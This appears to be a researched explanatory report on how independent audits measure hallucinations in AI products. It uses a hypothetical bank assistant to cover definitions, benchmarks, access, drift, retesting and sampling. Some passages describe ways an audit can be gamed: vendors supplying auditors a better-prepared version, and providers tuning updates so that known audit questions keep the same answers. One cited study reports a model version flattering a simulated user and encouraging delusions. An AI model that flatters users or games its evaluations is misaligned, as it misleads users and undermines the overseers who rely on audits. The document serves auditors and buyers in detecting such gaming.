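# Third-party testing for hallucinations in AI products: what independent audits can and cannot verify about factual accuracy

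## What a hallucination audit is and who uses it

In a hallucination audit, an organisation that neither builds nor buys an AI product tests how often the product states falsehoods. The auditor asks the product questions, checks the answers against trusted sources, and reports the share that failed. Most of the products are chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a customer cannot tell the two apart by tone. Vendors, buyers, certifiers and insurers use the results.

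A hypothetical bank has a customer-service assistant that answers 50,000 questions a month about fees and card rules. A software company (the vendor) built the assistant on a language model that it rents from an AI developer, and the bank (the buyer) supplies the fee sheets and card terms. An outside auditor will check 400 responses, equivalent to 0.8% of one month's traffic, and the bank will want to use the results to draw a conclusion about all 50,000.

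### Hallucination, accuracy and groundedness

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations automatically, also includes credible output that departs from the provided context. An auditor needs this wider definition when a product works from documents. A hallucination is therefore an output that presents as fact something that is false or that the product's sources do not support.

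That definition covers two different properties, factual accuracy and groundedness. An answer is factually accurate if what it says is true. It is grounded if it agrees with the documents the product received or retrieved, even if those documents are wrong.

Suppose the bank raised its fee on foreign card purchases from 2% to 3% in March, but nobody replaced the old fee sheet in the assistant's document store. If a customer asks about the fee in April and the assistant answers 2% from the old sheet, the answer is grounded but wrong. If the model happens to generate 3% with only the old sheet to go on, the answer is accurate but ungrounded, and the bank has no reason to expect the model to be right next time.

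Both answers count as hallucinations, but they need very different fixes. To fix the first, someone at the bank has to update a document. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, lists "outdated references" among eight patterns of hallucination and notes that the model itself has no issues in this pattern. A test that checks only groundedness would pass the 2% answer every time.

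Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "factuality" and "faithfulness" for roughly the same split. Its example of a faithfulness error is a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it. The paper groups such errors with "intrinsic" hallucinations, but Shoeibi and colleagues classify nearly the same example as "external", their word for extrinsic. Because the same mistake can carry opposite labels, readers of an audit report that does not define "hallucination" cannot be sure what the word covers.

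The measured hallucination rate also depends on the definition used, sometimes by a lot. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports on a test by Saturn, a British firm that sells AI to financial advisers. Saturn put 121 money questions to 18 models, five times each, and found an average accuracy of 43% across the 17 models still current. A response passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. At least 55% of the failures were incomplete answers, and an answer that leaves out a deadline has not necessarily stated anything false. Fabricated rules made up 6.1% of failures and out-of-date regulatory guidance 2.3%, so roughly one response in twenty failed for an invented or superseded rule. The share of responses containing a false statement could be higher, since the remaining failures fell into other categories.

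One in twenty is much smaller than the headline's 57%, but it is still a practical problem in September 2026, after several generations of better models. The rate does not apply to the bank's assistant, because Saturn tested general chatbots and the assistant can draw on the bank's own documents. The bank is paying to find out whether those documents help enough.

### How an assistant produces an answer

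A bank customer asks an AI product, "What does it cost to use my card in Spain?" The product's software first attaches the vendor's instructions, such as to answer only from the bank's documents and give no investment advice. A retrieval system then searches the document store, which the vendor has divided into short passages, and picks the passages that best match the question. The language model receives the instructions, passages and question as one long text and generates a reply word by word. Filters then check the reply. Shoeibi and colleagues describe checks that extract individual claims from a draft, compare them with the retrieved text and block those without a source.

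An error can enter at any of these points. The fee sheet may be out of date. Retrieval may return the passage on debit cards for a customer who holds a credit card, or the model may skip an exception in the small print, and the filter may then miss the error. The customer sees only the final text, and so does the auditor unless the vendor shares its logs.

Retrieval compensates for a weakness in the model. OpenAI explains that models first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but arbitrary facts that seldom appear in the text, such as a pet's birthday, follow no pattern. Unless the model is given such a fact, it can only produce a plausible answer. A particular bank's fee for foreign purchases is one such fact.

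The same question can also get different answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so two replies can diverge early and give different figures. A small change in the question's wording can also change which passages the retrieval system returns. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different incorrect titles.

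Answers can also change over time, because vendors change models, instructions and documents and may not tell anyone. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but some gave outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent. A daily test like this cannot easily separate chance from a change in the product. For the bank, one correct reply about Spain is weak evidence that the next customer who asks will also get a correct reply.

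### Benchmarks, vendor tests, audits and certificates

Four kinds of evidence about hallucinations circulate in the market, and sales material does not always keep them apart.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | What they examine | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model benchmark | A research group or testing company | A language model, on a fixed set of questions | A score for comparing models |
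| Vendor's own test | The company that sells the model or product | The version and settings the company picks | A figure in a launch post or sales document |
| Third-party audit | An organisation that neither builds nor buys the product | The product as customers use it, against stated requirements | A report of findings |
| Certification | A certifier | Evidence from tests and audits | A statement that listed requirements were met |

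*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures what models can recall and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct. This result helps a vendor choose a model, but it doesn't give the bank an error rate, because the questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering and aren't based on the bank's documents. Artificial Analysis also lists a benchmark for banking customer support, which is closer to the bank's use but still doesn't use the bank's own knowledge base.

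Artificial Analysis calculates the benchmark's "hallucination rate" by dividing the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including those where the model declined to answer. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 11 therefore has a rate of 10 out of 21, or 48%, although only 10 of its 100 responses were false. An audit normally reports a hallucination rate as a share of all answers or of all claims, where a claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be checked on its own. Auditors have to specify in the report which they used. If every answer contained five claims and exactly one was false, the rate would be 100% by answers and 20% by claims.

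A different weakness of vendors' own figures is that outsiders may lack the information needed to judge them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model. The hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% later the same afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version and run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate. That may be true, but a few percentage points is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the model's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Without that number, an outsider cannot work out how much of the change could be due to chance.

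An audit is supposed to keep the vendor from judging its own product. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the supplier of a product the first party, its purchaser or user the second, and an independent entity the third. A third party can still have an interest in the result. Saturn, for example, is a third party to the chatbots it tested, but it also sells AI for financial advice. An auditor paid by the vendor has an interest too. An auditor therefore has to show how independent it is of both the vendor and the purchaser or user.

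Researchers do not agree on what else the word "audit" requires. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves it for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" when the developer's processes come in as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the safety and security claims of leading AI developers, includes both and asks for deep access to non-public information. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three conditions from aerospace:

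- an independent, external auditor
- a traceable process that follows a standard
- evidence from the same level as the fault, so that a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system

They report that practices called AI audits often lack such conditions. They also cite a count in which over 57% of responsible AI measures targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

The aerospace conditions suit the bank best, because the old fee sheet is a fault of the system that no test of the model would find. A full hallucination audit is therefore a documented third-party examination of the whole product against requirements set in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems right for safety claims, but it matters less for fees, because an auditor with the bank's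 current price list can check a reply without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Even when the whole product is tested, the result depends on the method. In a pilot programme, NIST (2025) tested complete applications, including one that gave travel directions. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, that application scored 0.72 on prepared prompts and 2.88 when human testers tried to make it fail.

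Certification comes after testing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) sets out the international vocabulary, in which a test only produces information about a product, while an attestation states that the product has fulfilled specified requirements. An attestation is called a supplier's declaration if the vendor issues it and a certification if an independent body does, as with certificates under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

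What a certificate establishes depends on its requirements. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe. Likewise, a certificate that requires a company to test for hallucinations is evidence that the company does the testing, but it does not limit the error rate unless the requirements set a maximum.

### Who wants what from the result

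The vendor wants to sell the assistant to other banks. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the benefits of an audit to developers, including an advantage in procurement, early warning of expensive failures and possibly evidence in court. Most of these benefits are greater when the audit reports a low hallucination rate, so the vendor has a reason to prefer easy questions and a narrow scope.

The bank needs to know which answers go wrong, because an average over all topics is of limited use if the errors cluster on overdraft charges. It may also want a record that it took reasonable care before releasing the assistant to customers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) takes a broader view, presenting assurance as a way to build confidence in AI and drive its adoption. For the bank, an audit that shows a bad assistant should not be trusted is at least as useful as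 one that builds confidence.

The auditor wants a finding it can defend if someone disputes it, which favours precise and fairly modest statements. It also wants repeat business. The certifier has to decide yes or no, so it needs a requirement clear enough that a product can be shown to fail it.

An insurer offering AI liability cover will look beyond the overall hallucination rate to the severe errors, meaning hallucinations that could cause material harm or loss if a user acted on them. A wrong answer about a charge, for example, can lead to refunds and complaints, while one about a branch's opening hours costs almost nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, partly because nobody has characterised the risks well. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from June 2026, describes insurers as already factoring assurance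 practices into coverage decisions, but techUK is a trade association helping to build the British assurance market, so it is not a neutral observer of demand.

The audit of the bank's assistant follows a fixed order. The auditor first specifies which version of the product, which documents and which users the audit covers. It then chooses the questions and sets a reference answer for each, meaning the answer or source it will check the output against. It collects the 400 responses and grades them using people, automated judges (language models that grade another product's answers) or both. It calculates the hallucination rate and the range of true rates compatible with the sample. Finally, it writes the report that the certifier and the insurer use as their starting point.

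## Defining the product under test and when a result expires

Each part of the bank's assistant, from the rented model to the filters, can change without the others. Before testing, the auditor and the bank must agree on the system boundary, meaning which of these parts count as the product. They must also agree on the operating envelope: the users, tasks, data, tools and limits within which the bank approved the assistant and the auditor will test it. If the bank approved it for questions about fees and card rules, a customer's request to compare mortgages falls outside the envelope, and the audit provides no evidence about the reply.

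### Why testing the model is not enough

Researchers usually test a model through its programming interface (API), which lets software send it questions directly. Customers use a product built around the model, which can perform differently. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat website. They ran nine benchmarks between March and May 2026 and asked every question five times. To keep the comparison fair, they opened a new chat for each question, turned off memory, and submitted to both channels within seconds of each other.

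The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the websites on average. On 200 questions from AA-Omniscience, the knowledge benchmark described earlier, API answers were correct 49.9% of the time and website answers 46.0%. For Gemini 3 Flash Fast, the figures were 63.1% and 53.3%. The website occasionally scored higher, so an auditor can't estimate its score by subtracting a few points from the API's. Giving the API publicly circulated copies of the websites' hidden instructions only reduced the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

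Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the website ran the same version of each model, so different versions may explain part of the gap in accuracy. Whatever the cause, an auditor who reported the API score as the website's accuracy would be wrong.

The bank's assistant is further from the bare model than these chatbots are, because it answers from the bank's documents. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind the AIUC-1 standard, argued that testing only the underlying model "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". It made this argument in *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It was writing about AI agents, which take actions as well as answer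 questions, but the argument applies just as well to an assistant that quotes fees.

### What the auditor records

A later reader needs enough detail to tell whether the product in use is still the one the auditor tested.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, full version name, and whether that name can point to newer versions | The model writes every reply |
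| Instructions | The full text, or a dated copy that the vendor keeps | They determine what the assistant does when it finds no relevant document |
| Retrieval sources | Every document with its date, and the search settings | The assistant quotes fees from the sheet it finds |
| Tools | Anything the assistant can search or operate | A web search could bring in another bank's fees |
| Filters | The checks on replies and how strict they are | A stricter filter may replace wrong answers with refusals |
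| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limits and memory | They can change the reply to the same question |
| Language | The languages of the questions and documents | A test in English is weak evidence about replies in Spanish |
| User group | Customer type, account type and region | Business customers may pay different fees |
| Date | The time of each response | It shows which changes came before and after the test |

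A vague description of the audited product favours the vendor. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the vendor chooses which agent to submit for that certificate, and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a related mistake, in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and readers assume the others are just as good. Any other bank that buys the assistant would load its own documents, so it could not infer its own hallucination rate from a low rate at the first bank.

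### What each kind of access shows

An auditor with black-box access can only ask questions and read the outputs. White-box access includes the model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access covers documents about how the developer built and tested it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for white-box and outside-the-box access, and for auditors to disclose which kind they had. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet come up.

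White-box access adds fairly little to a hallucination audit, because an auditor can see that a model quoted the wrong fee without inspecting its internals. The practical choice at the bank is between four sources of evidence.

| Access | What the auditor can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The reply a customer would get, after retrieval and filtering | The retrieved passages, the model version and any draft that a filter blocked |
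| Programming interface | Many replies quickly, often with control over settings | Anything that only the customer's version adds |
| Production logs | Real questions and replies and, if the vendor stores them, the retrieved passages | Questions nobody has asked yet, and any entries the vendor left out |
| Internal records | Instructions, version history, change logs and earlier test results | Whether the running product matches the paperwork |

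The public interface is the best source for the hallucination rate because it shows what customers read, but the logs are better for explaining errors. If the assistant quotes an outdated fee, the logs can show whether it found an old fee sheet or ignored a current one. Without the logs, the vendor and the auditor may argue about the cause. *Access Denied* (2025) attributes disputes over audit methods largely to auditors having too little access.

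### Specially prepared versions and terms that forbid testing

A vendor that knows about the audit could give the auditor a better product than customers get, with a more expensive model, tidier documents or a stricter filter. The difference can also be innocent, since a vendor's test copy is often just newer than the live one. At the lowest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors largely take the company's word on whether the two match. At the next level, they verify that the system they examined is the one in use. The paper also recommends test environments where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests, and compares them to car emissions tests run by regulators.

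*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how a provider that knows an auditor's questions could tune an update to keep those answers the same while others change. Asking the same questions again would not reveal this. One remedy is to have secure hardware sign a record of the exact configuration that produced each reply, but this requires the provider's cooperation, and the infrastructure to do it at commercial scale does not yet exist.

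The bank has a simpler defence, because it controls the customer accounts. It can open ordinary accounts for the auditor, who can then mix the 400 questions in with the month's 50,000, at about 13 a day out of nearly 1,700. If the vendor also provides a test account, the auditor can ask the same questions through both types of account and investigate any clear difference. The product may change partway through the month, which is one reason to record the time of each response.

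Contracts can also limit testing. Wang and colleagues warn that platforms' terms may restrict automated use of their websites, even for research. They limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, 400 questions would take less than nine hours. Researchers testing legal research tools also faced a dispute over access. The bank can avoid most of these problems by writing audit rights into its contract with the vendor and checking that the model developer's terms allow the test. If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count the refusal against the company.

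### Evidence that hosted models change

The vendor rents its model, which runs on someone else's computers and can change there. Some model names are meant to switch to newer versions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 14 conversations with a simulated troubled user through the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 and compared the results with those another project had obtained from the same name in August. Harmful behaviours such as flattery and encouraging delusions outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, and by October the ratio had reversed. The study did not measure factual errors, but it shows that a name like this does little to identify the model behind it.

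Developers also offer versions with fixed names, but these can change too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first words of a reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when a model hasn't changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a model has about a one in five chance of changing in any three months.

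Providers varied widely around that average. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per model per year, and OpenAI had none across 19 models. Nearly all the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method detects changes but doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

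One fixed version, OpenAI's GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, appears in three of these studies, with different results:

- Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it between June and December 2025.
- Ristea and Mavroudis sent it the same request 11,600 times between March and May 2026. OpenAI attaches a code to each reply that identifies the configuration behind it, and they counted 129 different codes.
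- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used it to evaluate other AI agents, with eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in every June run.

A code may change with the hardware while the answers stay the same, so 129 codes do not necessarily mean 129 different behaviours. The June result is more worrying, but it is a single case. A fault in the test software could also produce a row of zeros, although the paper reports checking the protocol and the model name. A fixed version name probably lowers the risk of an unannounced change but does not remove it.

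Some of a model's behaviors can also change while others stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a fixed model version in June and August. By August, one component of its bias had halved, a related component had not changed, and the model had started refusing two veterinary questions. At the bank, answers about overdrafts could similarly get worse while the overall hallucination rate barely changed.

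Two tests of a product can give different results even when the product has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which the same version of a model gave different answers on a repeat run 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. At those rates, between 11 and 28 of the bank's 400 answers would differ on a second run. Results may also vary with the day of the test. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that chatbots' scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on one day. The order of the questions also changed from day to day, which may account for some of the difference.

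The vendor may not know about a change either. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), model providers give dates for changes to their products, but not for changes to how they run a version that keeps its name. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but its contract allows it to end the service on 30 days' notice. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, gives as little as three days' notice before redirecting a model name to a different model.

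### Which changes call for a retest

A material change is a change to the product or its use that is large enough to put an earlier test result in doubt. AIUC's submission lists changes that should count, and says that the list is not complete:

- the model, its version or provider, further training, or safety settings
- instructions, policies, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails
- data sources, and the kind of data the product meets in use
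- tools, connected systems and outside communications
- permissions, spending authority and approval limits
- memory, autonomy and work with other agents
- monitoring, logging and human oversight
- hosting, the technical environment and critical suppliers
- scale, location, customer population, line of business or intended use
- new threats, incidents, falling performance or newly discovered abilities

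A change in the customer population is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If the bank opened the assistant to small businesses, they would ask it questions about merchant fees that the auditor never asked.

Taken literally, the list would make correcting a typo in the instructions a reason to retest. AIUC instead matches the retest to the change, and prefers a targeted reassessment when someone can demonstrate which parts the change doesn't affect. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much change is too much, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus on this. The bank and its auditor should agree on the thresholds before the first test, when neither knows which of them the thresholds will favour.

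A new model is the clearest case for a full retest, because even one that is better on average can get questions wrong that the old model answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) study these "negative flips" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor answered the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested fairly small models without extended reasoning, so flips may be less common in the largest models.

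A newer model can also be worse on average. *The Moving Target* (2026) measured 40 steps from one generation of an open model to the next. Scores on trustworthiness tests rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by an average of 3.1 points.

Changes to retrieval can do damage that is harder to notice. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword search with three newer retrieval systems. Each lost useful passages for some questions, and 15% to 21% of the answers to those questions went from right to wrong. These were only 0.3% to 0.5% of all the questions for which the keyword search had found a useful passage. At the bank, the same share would mean roughly 150 to 250 newly wrong replies a month, but only one or two in a test of 400. The auditor would do better to compare the passages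 the old and new systems retrieve, then check the answers where a useful passage has disappeared.

### Retesting by calendar or by change

A calendar retest happens on a fixed schedule, as with AIUC-1's quarterly tests. It can catch changes that nobody announced, but perhaps not for months. If an unannounced change made the assistant worse the day after a quarterly test, the assistant would give about 150,000 replies before the next one. Some of the money spent on calendar retests will also go to retesting products that haven't changed.

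Retesting a product when it changes focuses effort where the risk is, but it requires someone to know about the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on hosted models write down how the model must behave and test updates against those rules. This works well when a company chooses to move to a new version, but it can't stop the model's provider from making an update without telling anyone.

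Cheap monitoring can fill part of the gap. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of their hourly check at $0.14 per model per year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a short benchmark. The check requires access to the model's probabilities. When they checked OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, these were available for only 23% of the models they could reach. The check also covers only the model, so it would not detect a new fee sheet. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test items and rerunning it after every change of provider, version or settings, and also every quarter or so.

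The bank probably needs to retest both after known changes and on a schedule. A new model version should trigger a full retest, and a new document should trigger a targeted one. A quarterly test could catch changes that nobody reported. An insurer whose cover depends on measured accuracy would also want recent figures.

### What the bank's January result still supports

Suppose the auditor collects its 400 responses in January. In February the bank replaces its fee sheet with one that has new overdraft charges, and in March the vendor swaps the model for a newer one.

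After the February change, the January responses about overdraft charges no longer match what customers see. The auditor has to ask those questions again, after updating the reference answers so that it doesn't mark correct new charges as errors. Outdated reference answers are common in old tests. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found them for between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in five widely used factuality benchmarks. The January results for other topics, such as replacing a lost card, remain good evidence if the logs show that the assistant still retrieves the same passages for them.

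The model swap in March affects every topic, because the new model writes all the replies. The January hallucination rate no longer estimates the current rate, which could be higher or lower. Suppose the auditor repeats all 400 questions and finds that the new model corrects six wrong answers but gets four wrong that the old model got right. The hallucination rate has fallen by half a percentage point. A report that gave only the new rate would omit the four new errors, which are 1% of the sample and equivalent to about 500 wrong replies a month to questions the assistant used to answer correctly.

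The January result still shows what share of that configuration's answers to the test questions contained hallucinations in January. The bank can use it as a baseline for the March retest, or as evidence of the care it took if someone later complains about a January reply. In April, however, the vendor cannot present the January rate as current. Some individual findings stay valid longer than the rate. If the auditor found that two of the bank's documents contradict each other on cash withdrawals, changing the model does not fix the documents.

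The product's answer about the fee on foreign card purchases would be wrong even if the vendor had kept the old model. In January the auditor rightly passed answers that quoted 2%. The bank raised the fee in March, but the fee sheet still lists the old rate, so the same answer became false without any change to the product. Monitoring the software would not reveal this, so the bank has to tell the auditor whenever it changes a price.

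## Choosing the questions to ask

An error rate describes only the population of questions the auditor sampled. Suppose the bank's assistant handles simple questions about card fees well but often goes wrong when two charges apply at once. An auditor who asks mostly simple questions will report a low hallucination rate, and one who asks mostly about combined charges will report a high one. Both rates can be accurate for the questions asked, but neither measures how often the bank's customers get false answers, which is what the bank wants to know.

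### Four sources of questions

An auditor can take questions from a public benchmark, pay experts to write them, have testers try to make the product fail, or randomly sample real customer questions.

| Source | What it estimates | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | How one model compares with others on a fixed set of questions | Little, because the reference answers already exist | The questions are not the bank's, and the vendor may have seen them |
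| Questions written by experts | Performance on topics the experts consider important | Expert time for every question and answer | Experts write more clearly than customers, and may not know how common each question is |
| Adversarial scenarios | Whether someone can make the product fail, and how | Skilled testers' time | The failure rate depends on the testers' skill and persistence |
| Random sample of real use | How often customers get false answers | Access to logs, privacy work and a new reference answer for each question | It contains few rare questions and none that customers have yet to ask |

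The wording of a question matters as well as its topic. One benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) is built from questions that reflect what many users want to know, such as "cristian mijares record" and "kevin abstract hometown". A bank employee writing test questions would probably write "What is the fee for card purchases in a foreign currency?", while a customer types "card spain charge". The product may retrieve different passages for the two versions and so give different answers.

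The bank's auditor should take its main hallucination rate from a random sample of real use, because the other three sources cannot be used to estimate the rate customers experience. The auditor can also ask the bank's complaints staff to write extra questions about expensive mistakes, and report those results separately. If the audit takes place before launch, there are no logs to sample, and call-centre transcripts are probably the best substitute, although people may ask a chatbot things they would never phone about.

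### Public benchmarks and why their rankings disagree

The knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience now has 3,000 questions. Models get one attempt at each and cannot use tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 79%, on a version that leaves out the questions that had become too easy.

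The ranking by hallucination rate is quite different. On Artificial Analysis' current list, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by the very small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Because this rate leaves out correct answers, a model with little knowledge can do well by declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, or 57% of those it did not get right.

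A new model can rise in an accuracy ranking and fall in a hallucination ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model attempted more questions, and the two models' net scores were level. A vendor could truthfully advertise the newer model as more accurate even though a competitor could show that it hallucinates more.

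Rankings also depend on where the model has to find its answers. The FACTS suite, which Google researchers built, averages four tests: recalling facts from memory, searching the web, working from a supplied document and answering questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 68.8%, when the suite launched in December 2025. The launch scores predate today's models, but they show how much a model's rank can vary between tests. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth of 15 models at recall but second to last at working from a document, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth at recall and second at working from a document. The bank's assistant answers from documents, so a vendor that chose its model by the recall ranking could easily pick one that does poorly at that task.

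Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a leaderboard that measures only how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a text. OpenAI's SimpleQA tests only what models can answer from memory, using 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) leaves open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong, which means older SimpleQA scores counted some correct answers as errors.

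Benchmark designers also choose hard questions, since a test that every model passes cannot rank the models. For the recall test in FACTS, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. Those models would score close to zero on it, however well they handle ordinary questions. Vectara replaced its test set with a larger and harder one.

Removing easy questions can lower a model's score a lot. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the designers drop 50 that every model answers correctly, its score falls from 90% to 80% (40 of 50). Most scores fell for this reason when the current version of AA-Omniscience came out, although the models were the same.

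### Drawing a sample from real traffic

In a random sample of real use, every customer question has a known chance of entering the test. The auditor can also divide the questions into groups and sample each one separately. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. At the bank it takes six steps:

1. The auditor obtains a complete list of the questions from a stated period, such as the 50,000 from December. This list is the sampling frame, and a question that is missing from it cannot enter the test.
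2. It sorts the questions into groups by a written rule that uses only the questions, not the replies. At the bank, a question is routine if a single entry in one document answers it, and unusual otherwise.
3. It counts each group. Here 45,000 questions (90%) are routine and 5,000 (10%) are unusual.
4. It selects questions at random within each group. The auditor runs the selection itself, so that the vendor can't influence it, and records the method so that someone else can repeat it.
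5. It puts the selected questions to the assistant, grades the replies and calculates an error rate for each group.
6. It multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share of the traffic and adds the results.

Suppose the assistant gets 1% of routine questions and 21% of unusual questions wrong. If the auditor splits its 400 responses equally between the groups, it should find about these numbers:

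| Group | Questions a month | Responses checked | Errors found | Error rate | Real questions per response checked | Estimated errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 45,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 225 | 450 |
| Unusual | 5,000 | 200 | 42 | 21% | 25 | 1,050 |
| Both | 50,000 | 400 | 44 | 3% weighted, 11% unweighted | | 1,500 |

The weighted rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. An auditor who skipped the weighting would divide 44 errors by 400 responses and report 11%, nearly four times the rate customers experience, because half the test came from a tenth of the traffic. The equal split is still a reasonable design if the auditor applies the weights, because it provides 200 responses from the group that produces 70% of the errors, making it easier to find out what is going wrong.

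The auditor could instead copy the real proportions, with 360 routine questions and 40 unusual ones. It would then expect about 12 errors in 400 responses, which is 3% without any weighting. The bank's auditor uses this design for its main test because any reader can check the result with one division. However, 40 responses give only a rough error rate for unusual questions.

The weights can go out of date even if the assistant stays the same. If the bank launched a complicated new account and the share of unusual questions doubled to 20%, the overall rate would rise to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If an auditor publishes the rate for each group, readers can redo this calculation when traffic changes.

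The auditor also has to choose between grading the replies already in the logs and asking the logged questions again. The logged replies are the ones customers received, but they come from records the vendor keeps. Asking again lets the auditor collect its own evidence from the current version of the product, but some questions will no longer make sense, such as one about a service outage in December. The bank's auditor asks again and sets such questions aside, noting how many there were.

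### Privacy, rare languages and conversations

Customers include names, account numbers and financial details in their chats, so the bank may not be able to give an outsider its raw logs. It can instead let the auditor select questions by reference number, then remove personal details from only the selected ones. If the bank deleted every message containing personal details before the selection, it would lose many disputes about particular charges. Those are probably harder than average, so the measured hallucination rate would be too low. Where a question makes no sense without the details, the bank can substitute an invented name and a similar amount.

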